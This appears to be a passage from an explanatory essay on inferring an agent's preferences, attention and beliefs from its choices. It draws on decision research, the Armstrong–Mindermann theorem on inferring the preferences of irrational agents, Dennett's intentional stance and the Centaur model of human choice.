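A weaker connection has nearly the same effect. If commute and quiet correlate at 0.95 and both follow bell curves, the two tenants will choose the same flat from a pair about 90 per cent of the time, so an observer who has picked the wrong variable will be right that often. If the city then opens a station beside a motorway, the flats with the shortest commutes may no longer be quiet. If the correlation falls to 0, the observer will be right only half the time, although the tenant's preferences have not changed.

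Agreement between judges can mislead an observer in the same way. Broomell and Budescu (2025), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, find that correlation between the cues is central to why experts agree. Two doctors who rely on different symptoms will reach similar verdicts if the symptoms usually occur together. Similarly, *Error Parsing* notes that in the lens model, correlations between the cues can affect matching more than the judge's weights do. A high value of G is therefore weak evidence that a judge relies on the right variables.

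The observer could ask the agent how much weight it gives each factor, but people often describe their own weights badly. In a study that Doherty and colleagues report, academics proposed salaries for a series of colleagues, and 40 of them also stated how much weight they gave each factor. For all 40, weights fitted to their earlier decisions predicted their further decisions better than their stated weights did.

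Negotiators who re-enacted a bitter strike at the Dow Chemical Company did no better. They rated 25 possible contracts that differed on four issues, such as the wage increase and the number of strikers to rehire. The weights they said they gave these issues did not closely match their ratings. They were also wrong about what their opponents cared about, though they had dealt with them for years and were confident that they knew.

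People do have some insight into their own choices. In another study, 40 accounting students rated 160 imaginary job offers, each with 19 features. Eleven of them later tried to pick out their own feature weights from those of all 40 students. Seven succeeded, when guessing would have produced less than one success on average. Doherty and colleagues compare this to recognising your own face in a set of photographs even if you cannot describe it well.

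Imaginary cases also let a researcher separate variables that always go together in the records. For example, the researcher can invent a noisy flat with a short commute even in a city that has none. The tenant might choose differently if the flat were real, though.

### What choices reveal about attention

An observer can also test which options the agent noticed, using a method the economists Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay devised in 2012. They assume that removing an option the agent has not noticed does not affect which of the others it notices. So if removing an option the agent didn't choose changes its choice, the agent must have noticed that option. Since it noticed the option and chose something else, it must prefer its original choice to that option.

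Suppose a tenant makes these choices from three lists:

| Flats on the list | Choice |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | A |
| A and B | B |
| A and C | C |

Masatlioglu and colleagues' theory can explain the tenant's seemingly inconsistent choice of A from the full list but not from either shorter one. Removing C changes the choice from A to B, so the tenant had noticed C and prefers A to it. Removing B changes the choice from A to C, so by the same reasoning the tenant prefers A to B. The tenant must therefore have overlooked A when taking B from a list that includes both. Perhaps the tenant compares every flat on a long list but takes the first acceptable flat on a short one.

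An agent's choices would still fail the test if they implied that the agent preferred A to B and also B to A, because inattention of this kind could not explain them.

The test is least informative about agents who choose consistently. If the tenant had taken A from all three lists, they might have compared all the flats each time or looked only at A. The test also covers only which options an agent notices, not which variables they know about, so a tenant who inspects every flat on the list but has never heard of damp would appear to have noticed everything.

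### Inferring what an ignorant agent wants

In 2016, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman proposed a method for inferring people's preferences from choices that may reflect ignorance, false beliefs or weak will. The method starts with many combinations of preferences, beliefs and degrees of impatience. It calculates how likely each one would make the observed behaviour, then uses Bayes' rule to work out which are most probable.

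In one example, someone walking towards a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and stops there to eat, even though another doughnut shop was closer to where they started. Someone who had wanted doughnuts all along would have gone to the closer shop. The route makes more sense if they preferred the café from a distance and gave in when the doughnuts were near.

A small calculation shows why it matters to allow for ignorance. An observer sees Ann eat at a café next to a noodle bar that she may not know about. Beforehand, the observer thought she was equally likely to prefer either place and, independently, equally likely to know or not know about the noodle bar. If she knows about both places, she goes to the one she prefers nine times in ten. If she doesn't know about the noodle bar, she goes to the café.

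| What the observer assumes | Chance that Ann prefers the noodle bar | Chance that she goes there once someone mentions it |
|---|---|---|
| She knows about the noodle bar | 10% | 18% |
| She may not know about it | 37% | 39% |

Both observers saw the same visit to the café. The one who treats Ann as fully informed mistakes her ignorance for a preference, and so predicts poorly what she will do when she becomes aware of more.

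Evans and colleagues reported that their method drew conclusions similar to those people drew from the same behaviour. But it can detect only the faults that researchers have built into it. If Ann avoided the noodle bar because of a superstition they had not included, the method would have to attribute her behaviour to something else. In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) find that existing methods for modelling other agents often have the same limitation, because they need restrictive assumptions, including some prior knowledge of the agent.

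### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits an agent's behaviour, a principle known as Occam's razor, doesn't remove the need for such assumptions. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They divide any explanation into a reward, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. An observer sees only the actions, not the reward or the planner.

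At least three absurd explanations fit any behaviour perfectly:

- The agent is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what it does.
- The agent is perfectly anti-rational. It wants the opposite of what it does and always picks the worst action by its own standards.
- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces the behaviour regardless.

The proof measures the complexity of something by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Let *K* be the complexity of the agent's behaviour. The argument then has four steps:

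1. Anyone who has a complete explanation can use it to calculate the behaviour. No explanation can therefore be shorter than *K* by more than a small fixed amount.
2. To state the first absurd explanation, we need only describe the behaviour and add a short instruction: "give the agent a reward for doing this, and assume that it maximises its reward". Its length is *K* plus another small fixed amount.
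3. The other two explanations need similarly short additions, so all three are almost as simple as any explanation could be.
4. A realistic explanation also has to separate what the agent wants from the mistakes it makes. This takes extra information, so it is likely to be longer.

Watching more people would not help, because we can add the same short instruction to the end of even the most concise description of a whole population's behaviour.

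One reply is that observers have other evidence, such as what people say they regret or how their brains work. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that we still need an assumption to connect that evidence with what people want, for instance that people usually regret their mistakes. Most of us share such assumptions, which may be why we find it easy to say that someone who gives in to doughnuts and regrets it has made a mistake. Evans and colleagues' method also avoids the absurd explanations by leaving them off its list. These replies show how people infer preferences, but even if they are right, simplicity alone is not enough.

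The theorem is less of a problem for prediction. All the explanations that fit an agent's complete behaviour predict the same actions in every situation, so an observer who only wants to predict the agent need not choose between them. The choice matters to someone who wants to help the agent or judge whether it is rational. For example, the tenant in the damp flat may have made a mistake or may like damp, and the lease alone would fit both explanations.

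### Predicting by assuming that the agent is rational

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a way to predict an agent without any record of its past choices, which he called the intentional stance. Jago, in *Belief and Bounded Rationality*, sets out the method:

1. Treat the agent as rational.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want in the same way.
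4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants, given those beliefs.

People routinely predict what someone will do without knowing how they made other decisions. When we see someone waiting at a bus stop, for example, we expect them to get on the bus. Dennett's method of prediction includes working out what the agent ought to believe, which causes trouble when the agent's knowledge has gaps. A tenant in a rainy port ought to know about damp, so the method predicts that they will check for it, even if they know nothing about it.

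Jago's main objection is that the method treats agents as believing everything that follows from their beliefs. The method would predict that any student who has learned the rules will get full marks in every logic exam. Elga and Rayo faced the same difficulty with long proofs.

Dennett has the observer start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards when the circumstances require it. Jago asks how far down the observer should go. The logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed describing an agent's logical ability with a single number, which is how deeply a sentence can nest words such as "every" and "some" before the agent may go wrong. But someone who has spent months on one theorem will understand far more complicated claims about that subject than about another branch of mathematics. A logician might even prove a difficult theorem and then struggle with an apparently simpler consequence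 of it. No single number can describe such a person's ability, so the observer has to make a separate revision for each domain.

Jago limits the beliefs an observer can attribute to a person to a range between what the person has explicitly judged to be true and everything that follows from those judgements. This range may be wide, since a few axioms have endless consequences, but the observer can narrow it with evidence of how well the person reasons in the relevant domain.

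In an online discussion about predicting agents who know more than their observers, one participant proposed that we use the agent's beliefs near the domain where we know some of them. Everywhere else, we should use our own picture of the world to work out what would achieve the agent's goals. Suppose a mediocre physicist knows that the inventor of relativity believes time and space are relative, but doesn't understand what this means. The physicist should still use Newton's laws to predict how objects will move, even where these conflict with the inventor's beliefs.

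Another participant doubted that the observer needs two methods. We don't need a separate list of mechanics' beliefs to expect a mechanic to pick up a wrench, because we also believe that wrenches are useful for repairing cars. The observer would need a separate model only for behaviour that makes no sense to them, such as a mathematician filling a whiteboard with unfamiliar symbols.

The proposal works less well for an agent who knows less than the observer. An observer who knows about damp and fills gaps in the desert tenant's beliefs with their own will expect the tenant to avoid damp flats. The observer should fill a gap with their own belief only if they have some reason to think the tenant shares it. For example, they can reasonably assume the tenant knows that roofs keep out rain, but not that the tenant knows what black spots on a wall mean.

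### One model for many domains

In 2025 Marcel Binz and colleagues tried to predict people's choices across many domains with a single model, Centaur. They built it by further training Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on descriptions of 160 psychology experiments. The experiments covered gambling, memory, learning and other subjects, and included more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people.

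The researchers held back some participants' data to test the model. On average, Centaur assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choices these people made. Models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks assigned about 57 per cent, and the original Llama about 56 per cent. These are geometric averages, which penalise confident mistakes heavily. Centaur did better than the specialised models in nearly every experiment.

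Predicting the choices of new participants in familiar experiments is a fairly easy test of generalisation, so Binz and colleagues also changed the tasks. They gave one experiment a new story, with magic carpets in place of spaceships. They added a third option to a task that had offered two, and tested Centaur on logical reasoning, which its further training had not included. Centaur predicted people's choices better than the original Llama in all three cases. This is evidence that some regularities in human choice hold across domains, although Llama's original training data may have included descriptions of similar tasks.

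Critics questioned whether Centaur makes choices the way people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues gave it a test of short-term memory in which people can usually repeat about seven digits. Centaur could repeat as many as 256, far more than a model that had captured the limits of human memory would.

Others focused on how the researchers tested Centaur. It usually predicted a person's next choice after seeing their earlier ones. Namazova and colleagues had it produce whole sequences of choices by itself, and found that its behaviour then differed from people's in important ways. Producing a whole sequence is harder because an early mistake affects every later choice. It is also closer to the task of predicting someone in a domain where the observer has no record of their choices.

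Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the task instructions from some experiments, and in one version replaced them with an instruction to give the same answer every time. On some tasks, Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised models did. Since it could not have relied on the original instructions, it must have used other patterns in the text, such as people's tendency to repeat a choice that has just been rewarded. A person told to give the same answer every time would have stopped following those patterns at once.
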